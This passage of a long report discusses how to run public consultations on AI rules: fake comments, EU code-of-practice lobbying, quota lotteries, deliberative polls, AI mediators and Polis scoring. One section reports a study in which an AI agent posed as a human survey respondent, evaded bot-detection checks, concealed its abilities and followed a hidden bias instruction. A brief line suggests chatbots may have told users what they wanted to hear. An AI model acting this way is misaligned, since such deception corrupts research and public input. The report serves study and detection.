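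Three of the firms agreed in 2021 to pay $4.4 million. Three more settled in 2023 for a total of $615,000, according to figures in Insurance Journal (2023).

The fake comments probably did not change the decision. According to its internal documents, the campaign aimed to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal, which suggests that the organisers already expected him to want it. A comment period is also not a vote, so if officials read comments for evidence and arguments, a million copies of one argument should count once. The fakes do the most harm when a sponsor or a newspaper cites the totals, or when staff miss a useful comment among the copies.

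Contacting the people named as commenters would have quickly exposed the stolen names. If 100 randomly chosen commenters all confirm that they wrote their comments, the convener can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the comments are fake (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). The check fails if the faker controls the email addresses used to contact them. Farrell and Schneier's *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming* warned in 2021 that investigators had caught the scheme because it was crude, and that AI would make convincing comments easy to mass-produce.

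### How the EU drafted its code for AI models

A process can also favor some participants even when all of them are genuine. The EU's AI Act sets rules for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, but leaves the details to a voluntary code of practice. A company that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the law.

Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening online session for the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI on 30 September 2024. They included AI companies, other businesses, copyright holders, civil society groups and academics. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that independent experts chaired four working groups and revised the text over three rounds, and that participants could comment in meetings or in writing within two weeks. As well as attending these sessions,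 model providers had dedicated workshops with the chairs, because the code applied mainly to them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the AI Act gives providers a leading role and other stakeholders a supporting one.

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, interviewed insiders and analysed lobbying papers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* alleges that the providers' extra access weakened the code. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of those invited to the workshops. About 350 other organisations could not attend, and sources said these organisations never received the promised minutes. In the larger meetings, they had to submit questions in advance through an online tool and vote for each other's questions, and officials normally considered the ten most popular. They could not unmute themselves and could react to speakers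 only with emojis. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft, when, according to one participant, officials said only minor changes were possible.

The investigators also compared texts and found that Google and Microsoft had asked in identical words for large-scale illegal discrimination to move from the mandatory list of risks to the optional one. The drafters moved it in the third draft. The timing fits the charge but doesn't prove that the request caused the change, since the drafters could have had their own reasons. Google also complained to the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered model developers. It was right about the numbers, but access to the drafters probably mattered more.

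A Commission spokesperson replied that "No one received any 'structural favouring'" and that all participants had the same opportunity through the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The claim that everyone had the same channels is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description of separate workshops. A better defence is that providers know which requirements they can meet, and that the law did not require the Commission to include civil society.

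The critics also objected to the outside contractors who supported the drafting. Insiders said these consultants prepared meetings and summarised written input. The lead firm had won a Microsoft partner award, and Google, Meta and Microsoft were paying members of a think tank in the consortium. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman. A public administration professor they consulted cautioned that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. Still, whoever summarises the written input has some power over which comments the drafters notice.

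Late in the process, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that leading US companies were getting private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. The Commission published the final code in July 2025. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the AI Act, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that model providers had obtained "important concessions" but that legislators had secured provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. *Regulating AI Agents* counts 24 signatories to the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta.

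A convener can hold separate technical meetings without giving one side this much of an advantage by publishing the minutes within days, sending every draft to all participants at the same time, and recording who asked for each change.

### What a lottery with quotas can repair

A lottery makes mass submissions and packed meetings harder because nobody can take part without an invitation. Suppose the city, where 40% of adults have a degree, invites 10,000 adults at random. If 7% of graduates and 2% of other people accept, the city gets 400 volunteers for 100 seats, and 70% of the volunteers have a degree.

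| | Invited | Volunteers | Seats without quotas | Seats with quotas | A volunteer's chance | An invited person's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 4,000 | 280 | 70 | 40 | 14% | 1% |
| Non-graduates | 6,000 | 120 | 30 | 60 | 50% | 1% |

Without quotas, 70% of the panel would be graduates. Quotas make the panel match the city and give invited graduates and non-graduates the same 1% chance, on average, of getting a seat. But 98% of the invited non-graduates turned the city down, and the 60 who get seats may differ from the rest in confidence, free time or trust in officials.

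Views that nobody measured are a bigger problem. Suppose half of each education group supports the chatbot and half opposes it, and supporters are three times as likely to accept the invitation. The volunteers will include 300 supporters and 100 opponents. Education quotas don't correct this, because supporters outnumber opponents three to one among both graduates and non-graduates. About 75 of the panel's 100 members will be supporters, even though the city is evenly divided. Sending 100,000 invitations to fill 1,000 seats would still produce a panel with about 75% supporters.

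The convener can ask about attitudes on the reply form and set quotas by attitude, but it needs to know how common each attitude is in the city. This would normally come from a survey, which reluctant people may also ignore. Making it easier to participate addresses the cause more directly. If payment, childcare and follow-up calls raised the opponents' acceptance rate from 2% to 4%, their share of the volunteers would rise from 25% to 40%.

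Quotas can also miss combinations of traits. A panel of 100 people split evenly between women and men, and between people under 45 and older people, could consist entirely of younger women and older men.

The more traits a convener uses to balance a panel, the harder it is to draw the panel fairly. In a small example, two seats must go to one woman and one man, one of them younger and one older. The volunteers are ten younger women, ten older men, one older woman and one younger man. There are 101 valid pairs, because any younger woman can serve with any older man, but the older woman can only serve with the younger man. If the convener picks one of these pairs at random, the older woman and the younger man each have about a 1% chance of a seat, while everyone else has about a 10% chance.

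An algorithm that Flanigan and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2021 fixes this by setting the probability of each valid panel. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) explains the version called LEXIMIN, which makes the lowest individual chance of selection as high as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on. In the example, it would pick the unusual pair one time in 11, which gives all 22 volunteers the same 9% chance.

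The algorithm cannot remove differences that the quotas create. In the city's lottery, 60 of the 120 non-graduate volunteers must get seats, so their average chance of selection stays at 50%, compared with 14% for graduates. The algorithm also does nothing for the 9,600 people who never volunteered.

### When the participant is an AI agent

Postal lotteries are expensive, so many conveners recruit from online survey panels, as public-input exercises on model behaviour usually do. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested how well an AI agent could pose as a panel member. Westwood used a prompt of about 500 words to instruct o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, to answer as a person of a given age, education, income and state. The agent kept a record of its earlier answers, imitated human mouse movements, and typed one key at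 a time with occasional mistakes.

The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of questions that researchers use to catch bots and careless respondents. It also hid abilities that would have exposed it as a bot, declining 97.7% of tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution. When Westwood added one sentence telling it never to answer negatively about China, the share of its answers naming China as America's main military rival fell from 86% to 12%.

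Westwood estimated how many such agents an attacker would need, using seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential election, each with about 1,600 respondents. Between 10 and 52 biased agents could have changed which candidate was ahead. Those polls were unusually close, and the attacker would also have to get the agents onto the panel and into the sample. Westwood judges that open-enrolment panels are most at risk and that samples drawn from postal addresses are probably immune.

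Later studies disagree about how often AI agents answer online surveys. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 detection tests on several AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Five tests separated the two groups well, and 2.4% of the in-person participants failed at least one of them. On seven online platforms, the share that did so ranged from 6% at Prolific to 41% at Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which stopped accepting new customers in July 2026.

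A study funded by Prolific found far fewer suspected AI responses. As Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports, the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not human, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and had not let outsiders examine its detector. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for Prolific, think the warnings overstate the danger. The findings may differ partly because the Prolific study used participants with high approval ratings, while the tests by Zhang and colleagues can also flag real people who paste text or look up answers.

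Zhang and colleagues doubt that many sophisticated agents went undetected, because beating the tests was unprofitable. Their most evasive agent cost $6.23 to run for a survey that paid $1. It was never caught, but its designer knew every test, could practise on the survey, and did not try to get past one of the five tests, Google's reCAPTCHA. Their reasoning holds for people who take surveys for money, but the expense would do little to protect a consultation on rules. At the same price, 50 fake participants would cost about $310, which a company hoping to win a contract or avoid a regulation could easily afford.

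New detection methods look promising. Dgani, Geva and Goldstein (2026), in *Just Be Human*, asked 11 questions on which people tend to make characteristic judgments, such as whether a large or a small hospital would record more days when over 60% of babies born were boys. They trained a standard classifier on answers from 914 people and from language models. Given one real person and one run of Westwood's agent, which they had left out of the training data, the classifier would rank the person as more human 98.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Three questions worked about as well as 11. But an attacker who knew the questions could train an agent to answer them like a person, so conveners would have to keep changing them.

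Every defence also catches or burdens some genuine participants. If 20 of 1,000 respondents are agents, a test that flags all of them and 2.4% of real people will flag about 44 respondents, 24 of them genuine. A convener should therefore phone flagged respondents before deleting their answers.

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) recommends tracking keystrokes, which means recording how each person types. Benefit claimants may reasonably object if the city could link that record to their case. Pasting alone is weak evidence that an answer was written by AI. In a pilot described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants recruited through Prolific copied or pasted on a page with an open question. Some conveners hide instructions in transparent text meant only for software, but a blind person's screen reader may read it aloud. *Detecting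 the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* warns that requiring long written answers may favour people who write easily. Identity checks exclude people without documents and discourage those who would criticise the city only anonymously.

For a panel of 60 or 100 people, the simplest defence is to invite them by post and meet them in person. This costs more and excludes people who cannot travel unless the convener also offers home visits or supervised video calls. A large online exercise can use several cheap tests and compare its results with those of a smaller, verified sample. Conveners should not exclude residents for using a chatbot to tidy up their own opinions.

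### Sortition for the people who train models

The same selection problem arises when people compare a model's answers to help train it. Companies often recruit whoever is available, and the model then learns that group's preferences. Sana and colleagues applied the LEXIMIN lottery to PRISM, a public dataset in which people from several countries scored language models' answers and gave details such as their age, religion and education. They used 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 raters to train small versions of Llama, Meta's downloadable language model, in several ways.

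The "hard panel" version used only the 5,737 comparisons from 145 raters, drawn by lottery to match US adults on seven traits. The "soft panel" version kept everyone but weighted each rater by their chance of being drawn. Its training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, was

L = (1/k) · Σ π(i) · L(i),

where k is the panel size of 145, π(i) is rater i's chance of a seat, and L(i) is the average loss on that rater's comparisons. This equals the average loss over all the panels that the lottery could have drawn.

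To evaluate the models, the researchers turned to the 75-clause constitution that about 1,000 Americans had helped to write in the 2023 exercise by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. They generated 40 questions for each clause and had GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, rank the answers five times. With the largest model, which had 8 billion parameters, the results were:

| Comparison | Share of rankings the first version won |
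|---|---|
| Soft panel against all raters unweighted | 52.0% |
| Hard panel against all raters unweighted | 61.8% |
| Hard panel against PRISM's own US sample of 230 raters | 57.6% |

All three differences were statistically significant, and the order was the same for two smaller models, but this is weak evidence that matching demographics caused the differences. The soft version has the same objective as the hard one on average, yet it gained only two points over an even split while the hard one gained almost 12. Much of that gap may come from the particular 145 raters, or from going through a tenth of the data roughly 20 times instead of all of it twice. The order did hold when Sana and colleagues shortened the training of the hard-panel version and of the one trained on PRISM's US sample.

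The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest. Only 56 of the 145 raters were in the United States, because the lottery matched people on traits such as age and religion but not on where they lived. The researchers acknowledge that demographic quotas are imperfect proxies for values.

### A representative sample or the people most affected

Even a perfect random sample may contain few of the people a rule affects most. If 5% of the city's adults claim benefits, a panel of 60 drawn by simple lottery will have three claimants on average and about a 5% chance of having none. Two or three people may find it hard to explain to the others what happens when an office stops a payment by mistake.

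In *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, Peter and Devlin (2025) argue against trying to align models with people in general, because this hides whose preferences the model follows. They would give specific communities more control over specific uses. They also don't think hiring diverse raters is enough, because paid raters tend to put what they believe the client expects ahead of their own views. A city that pays its panel members faces a milder version of this problem, and can reduce it by paying everyone the same amount whatever they recommend.

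The case for a representative sample starts from equality, since every resident lives under the city's decisions and pays for them. A lottery gives each resident a chance of a seat, and no one has to decide who counts as affected. That decision can determine the result. Claimants are affected by the chatbot, but so are caseworkers who may lose their jobs, people who will need benefits next year and taxpayers. The EU used similar reasoning when it gave model providers separate workshops because the code applied mainly to them. A convener that wants to give affected people extra weight should therefore distinguish people a system can harm from companies a rule would constrain.

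The city also has to decide whether organisations may speak for affected people. When Canada launched a National Council on Artificial Intelligence in October 2026, a civil society campaign mapped its members and found no clearly designated seat for civil society. *Canada's National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*, an open letter from AI by All, argues that civil society groups can represent people who may never enter an AI laboratory or a boardroom. Their staff can also attend weekday meetings and read a contract, which many claimants can't. But a charity's staff may disagree with the people it serves, or avoid offending a city that funds it. The city could hear charities as witnesses and keep the reserved seats for claimants.

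If the city reserves seats for claimants, it must also decide how to count the votes. Suppose it gives them 20 of the 60 seats, and 18 of them want the chatbot to offer a caseworker in every doubtful case. Of the other 40 members, 16 agree. Counting each member's vote equally gives 57% in favour. Weighting claimants by their 5% share of the population gives 42.5%, and the proposal fails. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. Claimants' votes should probably carry more weight in decisions about how the chatbot treats them, and the population-weighted result should carry more weight in decisions about how much the city spends. The city should publish both figures, and it should choose the rule before anyone votes so that it can't pick whichever result it prefers.

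## Informing participants and letting them deliberate

Most of the 60 residents on the city's panel have probably never thought about what a benefits chatbot should do when it is unsure of an answer. If a pollster phoned them, many would give an opinion anyway. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in the 1960s that people often answer survey questions without having a settled view, and that many give a different answer when asked again. Their answers can also depend on the wording. Residents might support a rule if told it would help the chatbot avoid wrong answers, but oppose the same rule if told it would make more people wait for a caseworker.

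Unfamiliar terms make technical questions harder still. In 2023 Meta held a forum on how chatbots should behave. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that before the event, only 34% of the American participants could pick the correct meaning of a chatbot "hallucination", a false statement that a model presents as fact. About 24% had no opinion on whether an entertaining chatbot should refuse questions outside its role. These people had volunteered for a weekend of discussion about AI, so the general public probably knew less.

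### How a deliberative poll works

Fishkin's method tries to replace such answers with opinions that people have had a chance to examine, by surveying a random sample before and after briefing, discussion and questions to experts. How far anyone can trust the result depends on the details of each step:

1. First survey. Everyone answers before seeing any material, because the briefing alone could change their views. Some questions test knowledge.
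2. Control group. The convener sets some willing people aside at random. They take both surveys but receive no briefing and attend no discussions.
3. Briefing. The document gives arguments for and against each proposal, and a committee of people who disagree with each other checks it first.
4. Small groups. Each has about ten people. On Stanford's online platform, software replaces the moderator: it manages the queue to speak, prompts people who have stayed silent and steps in if someone is abusive.
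5. Second survey. Participants answer in private and do not have to agree on anything.

The convener then calculates the effect of taking part:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (control after − control before).

For example, American participants in Meta's forum became more supportive of making entertainment chatbots refuse questions outside their role. Their average rating rose by 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 10. The control group's rating rose by 0.30 without any discussion, perhaps because of the news or because the first survey had made people think. That leaves 0.28 as the effect of the discussion, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

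### Texas: customers who would pay for wind power

In the 1990s Texas required electric utilities to consult the public before they asked to build or buy new sources of power. The state's Public Utility Commission wanted the utilities to consult scientific samples of people who had already had a chance to learn about the subject, according to the University of Texas at Austin (1998). Utilities held eight deliberative polls, starting in Corpus Christi in 1996.

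The Texas Tribune (2013) reported that the share of participants willing to pay about $2 to $5 more a month for renewable energy rose, on average, from 52% to 84%. At the Houston poll, the median amount people would pay for renewables rose from zero to $6.50 a month, according to the Environmental Defense Fund, and 78% ranked renewables as the utility's first or second priority.

The National Civic League's *Deliberative Polling and the Rise of Wind Power in Texas* recounts that the results surprised both the regulators and the utilities that had paid for the polls. This is good evidence that the sponsors had not steered participants to a conclusion the sponsors already wanted. The regulators also heard the discussions themselves, since the commission's chairman sat on the expert panel in Corpus Christi and other commissioners and staff took part elsewhere.

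Lehr, Guild and colleagues (2003), in *Listening to Customers*, credit the polls with contributing to 1,000 megawatts of new renewable energy projects. Nobody knows how much would have been built without the polls. Wind turbines were getting better and cheaper, ranchers and oil producers saw a chance to profit from them, and a 1999 state law required new renewable capacity. Saying in a survey that you would pay $5 a month is also easier than paying it. The polls' most plausible contribution was that utilities and politicians could no longer use the excuse that customers would refuse to pay anything extra.

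### America in One Room

America in One Room tested the method on immigration and health care, which divide Americans along party lines more sharply today than energy bills divided Texans. It brought 523 registered voters from across the country to Texas for a long weekend in September 2019, while a control group only answered the surveys. Fishkin and colleagues reported in 2021 that participants had become much less polarised in their policy views and felt less hostile to the other party.

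*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) later reanalysed 65 proposals from this event and three other American deliberative polls. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by an average of 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale. This is a modest change, but the average includes many proposals, such as those on chatbots, that had never split the parties much.

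The organisers surveyed both groups again about a year later. Participants differed from the control group in how they intended to vote and how they reported voting in 2020, which Fishkin and colleagues attributed to greater interest in politics. This lasting effect on behaviour does not show that participants kept the policy opinions they held at the end of the weekend. A sponsor that plans to rely on such opinions for years should ask both groups the same policy questions again.

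### Meta's Community Forums

Meta used the method to ask about its own products. For the October 2023 forum, the polling company YouGov interviewed 16,344 people from its online panels in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Of these, 1,545 took part in the weekend and 1,108 formed the control group. Participants discussed 38 proposals on Stanford's platform. The table shows the range of support across the four countries for some of the main proposals.

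| Proposal | In favour before | In favour after | Change beyond the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without telling the user | 34–45% | 25–38% | Fell in Brazil, Spain and the US |
| Use them if the user knows | 67–78% | 74–84% | Rose in Spain only |
| Use them if the user knows and can view and delete them | 67–78% | 78–88% | Rose in Brazil, Spain and the US |
| Be as humanlike as possible if the user knows | 46–53% | 52–63% | Rose in Spain only |
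| Offer friendly companionship only, not romance | 68–78% | 73–78% | Fell in Germany |
| Allow any use, including romance, if the user knows | 26–38% | 37–38% | Rose in Germany |

Chang and colleagues compared participants with controls on 36 ratings in each country, 144 in total. Thirty differed significantly, compared with about seven expected by chance alone, so deliberation changed some opinions. In the United States, however, only four of the 36 ratings differed significantly, compared with about two expected by chance. The Stanford team argues that unchanged opinions are also informative, because participants kept them after hearing the arguments against them.

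The control groups were an imperfect comparison because only 39% of the people invited to the forum took part, while 74% of the controls finished the second survey, so the two groups were no longer split purely at random. German participants started out more hostile to romantic chatbots than the German controls, with an average score of 3.77 compared with 4.83. Their average then rose to 4.31. Part of that rise may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually low first scores to rise when people answer again.

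Meta's public summary made the forum sound more persuasive than the data suggest. Broxmeyer (2024), in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, wrote that participants' perspectives changed "by as much as 20.5%" on some questions. That figure matches the increase in German participants who could say what a hallucination was, which measures knowledge, not opinion. She also wrote that deliberation increased agreement that past conversations could be used if people are informed. Compared with the control group, agreement rose only in Spain, and the share in favour fell slightly in Brazil and Germany.

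According to Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, the forum's results guided its approach to chatbot memory, its notices to users about AI, and its decision to give AI agents a more neutral manner by default. All three fit what participants said. But Meta has not published its earlier plans, so outsiders cannot tell what it would have done without the forum. Meta's list of the forum's effects omits the proposal to limit chatbots to friendly companionship, which more than 70% of participants in every country supported.

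A second forum on generative AI followed in October 2024, with 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. In *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, Meta reports support for AI agents that remember conversations and adapt to the user's region, but names no product it changed as a result.

In November 2025 Stanford ran an industry-wide forum with Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that the 503 participants, from the United States and India, favoured using AI agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to risky uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms instead of guessing. Stanford planned another forum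 for 2026 with more companies. A shared forum makes it harder for one company to shape the questions around its own product, but all six sponsors sell or use AI and have an interest in people accepting it.

### Where deliberation goes wrong

Control over the options matters even more than control over the briefing. Meta sets the agenda for its forums and develops the educational materials with Stanford and outside experts. The 2023 topics covered how chatbots should behave, but not whether Meta should add them to its apps. The wording also leaned towards approval. All three proposals on past conversations said that chatbots should use them "to offer the best user experience", which mentioned the benefit but not the loss of privacy. This may have raised support for two of the proposals, though participants still rejected the third, in which the user is not told.

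Fishkin responds to the charge of biased briefings by pointing to the advisory committee, whose members can object when an argument is missing or weak. Hewitt and colleagues, who use deliberative polls as a standard for judging AI models, concede that nobody can choose briefing material from a neutral position. How well a committee guards against bias therefore depends on the range of people on it. The Collective Intelligence Project helped vet the materials for the industry-wide forum, but in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* it also describes itself as having joined Stanford and the companies in convening people. It may have done the vetting well, but a reviewer from outside the partnership would be more convincing.

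Experts can steer people in the live sessions, where no committee has checked their answers. Letting the small groups write the questions reduces this risk, as does having at least two experts who disagree. Meta describes its panellists as industry experts who clarify contested issues and correct misinformation. An engineer may be the right person to explain how a chatbot stores conversations, but someone from a privacy group should also answer the question.

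Inside the small groups, confident or better-educated people may do most of the talking. A moderator can limit how long they speak, but that does not stop others from deferring to them. Groups can also drift to extremes. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned that people who discuss an issue with others who already agree tend to come away with a stronger version of their original view. In 2005 he and two colleagues put about 60 people into groups of either liberals from Boulder, Colorado, or conservatives from Colorado Springs. After discussing climate policy, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions, the liberals had generally become more liberal and the conservatives more conservative.

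Fishkin replies that his polls work differently. They mix people at random, give them arguments from both sides, and let them answer in private without a group verdict. He and several co-authors examined 2,601 combinations of group and issue from 21 deliberative polls, and found no routine or strong movement towards either extremes or the views of socially advantaged members. This is much more evidence than the Colorado experiment offers, though it comes from the method's own developers and applies only to groups run in this way. Random mixing works less well when most people already agree. If 80% of a panel hold the same view, about 17% of groups of eight will contain nobody who disagrees (0.8^8 ≈ 0.168). The convener can prevent this by putting at least two dissenters in every group.

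Even if a panel deliberates well, the rest of the public will not have deliberated. Suppose 45% of the city's residents want the chatbot to offer a caseworker in every doubtful case, and 70% of the panel do after two weekends of deliberation. The city cannot honestly announce that 70% of residents want this. Fishkin would say that the panel's figure shows what residents would think under better conditions, and this is a good reason to give it weight. But residents who never heard the arguments may be angry about longer waiting times. The city should publish both figures, along with the arguments that changed panel members' minds, so that other residents can judge those arguments for themselves.

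### Using an AI model as the mediator

Moderated weekends are expensive, and a human mediator can't combine a thousand written opinions. In the best-known test of an alternative, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system at Google DeepMind that they called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works in small groups, usually of five people who never talk to each other:

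1. Each person writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts a set of possible group statements.
3. A second model, the personalised reward model, predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. The software holds a simulated election with these predicted rankings and shows people the leading statements.
5. People rank the statements and write criticisms of the winner. The system then produces revised versions and people rank those.

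To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. The other members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The human mediators were participants who had received training and could earn a bonus, and they could not revise their statements after criticism. The system therefore narrowly beat amateurs at writing a summary, which is little evidence of how it would compare with a skilled mediator running a conversation.

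The critique round is better supported. In three sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the first one 64–68% of the time. To test whether they liked it more just because they had worked on it, the researchers gave another 245 people revisions from two versions of the system, one that received their criticisms and one that did not. People ranked the revisions that used their criticisms higher. Groups also moved closer to agreement after using the system, while groups that only exchanged opinions did not. The same team found similar results with a demographically representative UK sample.

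Critics have mostly objected to the goal rather than the statistics. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. The easiest way to write a statement that wins approval may be to leave out whatever people disagree about. All 60 residents would approve of "The chatbot should treat claimants fairly", but the contractor would not know what to build from it. In *Conversation Networks*, Roy, Lessig and Tang (2025) argue that AI should not come between people in a citizens' assembly, because working through a disagreement in person is part of what an assembly is for. They also want AI to refuse to judge what other people feel or want, which is the reward model's only function.

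Some of the system's developers accept part of this. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn that larger groups might get short, bland statements, and that people would struggle to check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions contained invented ones. They suggest splitting 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, then combining the tables in clusters of ten, and then combining the clusters. Participants could inspect the text at each level. However, a view held by one person at every table could disappear in the first round, even though 100 people share it.

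The Habermas Machine also gives participants no briefing. It works with whatever opinions people bring, so misinformed participants can agree on a misinformed statement. Another AI model could inform them. Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans chat with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, for an average of ten minutes. Most discussed policy proposals from earlier deliberative polls, while a control group talked about travel. Across the proposals, opinions tended to move in the same direction as they had in the polls, but the gap between Democrats and Republicans did not shrink as it had there. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear. A chatbot may help people learn about a proposal, but these results give no reason to think it can replace meeting people who disagree.

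*Habermolt* (2026) goes further and has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf to save them time. This might help collect opinions that people already hold, but the residents themselves would learn nothing, so it cannot replace informing them and letting them deliberate.

Whoever controls the mediator has a good deal of hidden power. Google DeepMind trained both of the Habermas Machine's models and chose the voting rule. Suppose three of five people prefer statement A to statement B. If the reward model wrongly predicts that one of those three prefers B, B wins the simulated election three to two, and the group may never see A. The model may make more of these errors for some people than for others, such as those who write in non-standard English. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that bias in the statements had shifted participants' views, but an operator could retrain the models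 later without anyone noticing.

The conflict of interest would be greatest if an AI company used its own model to summarise what the public thinks of its rules. The company would control the question, the briefing and the record of the answer. An independent convener should run the AI mediator instead, use the same version of it throughout, and publish the rejected drafts and predicted rankings with names removed. The convener should also let participants rank several drafts themselves, and run the same opinions through a model from a different developer. If the two models produce statements that would lead to different rules, people should write the final text.

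### Checking a briefing from outside

An outsider can learn a lot from the briefing document alone, provided that the convener publishes it. Stanford did so for its October 2025 poll on Colorado's AI law, described in the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, which had 254 participants and 340 controls. These checks need no cooperation from the sponsor:

- List the decisions that the sponsor faces on the subject and see which ones have no proposal. Complaints from users and lawsuits are a good place to find them.
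- Rewrite each proposal without its stated purpose. If "use past conversations to offer the best user experience" becomes "store and use past conversations", ask whether people would still answer in the same way.
- Ask a committed opponent of each proposal to find their best argument in the text. An equal number of points on each side means little if one side's are weak.
- Look up who reviewed the document, who funds them and whether they had another role in the event. Ask them which changes they requested and which ones the convener refused.
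- Check the facts that carry most weight, especially costs and error rates, and see whether they come from the sponsor.
- Compare the briefing with recordings of the expert sessions, if the convener has released them, to see whether a speaker introduced claims that nobody had vetted.

A critic with some money can also test the briefing directly by giving the original to 200 randomly chosen people and a version that opponents have rewritten to another 200. If support for a proposal differs between the groups by more than about ten percentage points, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the sponsor should not present the panel's answer as what any informed public would conclude.

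## Scoring agreement on statements: how consultation software finds consensus

A panel of 60 can settle its recommendations with a show of hands. If the city also put its chatbot questions to every resident online, a thousand people might send in several hundred suggestions, and hardly anyone would read them all. Consultation software has participants vote on one another's short statements, then calculates which statements have support on different sides of the issue. The best-known program of this kind is Polis, whose developers started work on it in 2012 and publish its source code. Governments including Taiwan's and Finland's have used it, and Anthropic used it for its 2023 exercise on model behaviour.

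### From votes to opinion groups

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, who include the program's developers, explain how it works. For the city's chatbot, the steps would be:

1. Seed statements. The convener describes the topic and writes some opening statements, so that the first residents have something to vote on.
2. Votes. The software shows each resident one statement at a time, and the resident clicks agree, disagree or pass. Nobody can reply to a statement, which makes it harder to drag the discussion off topic.
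3. Participants' own statements. Residents can add statements of up to 140 characters. The software records each author as agreeing with what they wrote.
4. Moderation. Under the strict setting, other residents see a new statement only after the convener accepts it. Under the permissive setting, they can see it at once and the convener can remove it later.
5. A map. The software builds a table with a row for each resident and a column for each statement, and enters +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. It drops residents with fewer than seven votes and fills each remaining gap with the average vote on that statement. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, then finds the two directions in which residents' votes differ most. These become the axes of a flat map, on which people who voted alike are usually close together.
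6. Opinion groups. A clustering method called k-means places a number of centres on the map, assigns each resident to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its residents, and repeats. The software tries between two and five groups and keeps the number that separates residents most cleanly. To stop the display from flickering, a new number must come out best four times in a row before it replaces the old one.

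In a 2015 Taiwanese consultation on Uber, the map's two axes captured 22% and 6.2% of the variation in votes, so it left out almost three-quarters of the differences between people. Filling in missing votes with averages also pulls people who voted on few statements towards the centre. To offset this, the software multiplies each person's distance from the centre by √(C/Cp), where C is the number of statements and Cp is the number that person voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements is moved twice as far from the centre. Small and colleagues call this correction "somewhat ad hoc".

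In *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, Grossi (2026) questions two methods that consultation platforms use: principal component analysis, which was not made for yes-or-no votes, and standard clustering, which can leave people far from the centre of their own group. Grossi also finds that almost nobody has studied which algorithms the platforms should use, although governments have commissioned reviews of the platforms themselves.

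### The group-aware consensus score

Once the software has its groups, it gives every statement a score called group-aware consensus. It estimates the share of each group that agrees with the statement, then multiplies these shares together:

score(c) = Π (1 + A(g,c)) / (2 + N(g,c)), multiplied over all groups g.

A(g,c) is the number of people in group g who agreed with statement c, and N(g,c) is the number who voted on it, including those who passed. A pass therefore lowers the estimate as much as a disagreement does. Adding 1 to the numerator and 2 to the denominator keeps a few votes from producing an extreme estimate. If three people in a group have voted and all three agree, the estimate is 4/5, and if nobody has voted, it is 1/2.

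Suppose the software sorts 1,000 residents into a group of 700 who mostly like the chatbot and a group of 300 who mostly distrust it, and that everyone votes on these two statements:

| Statement | Group of 700 | Group of 300 | All residents | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
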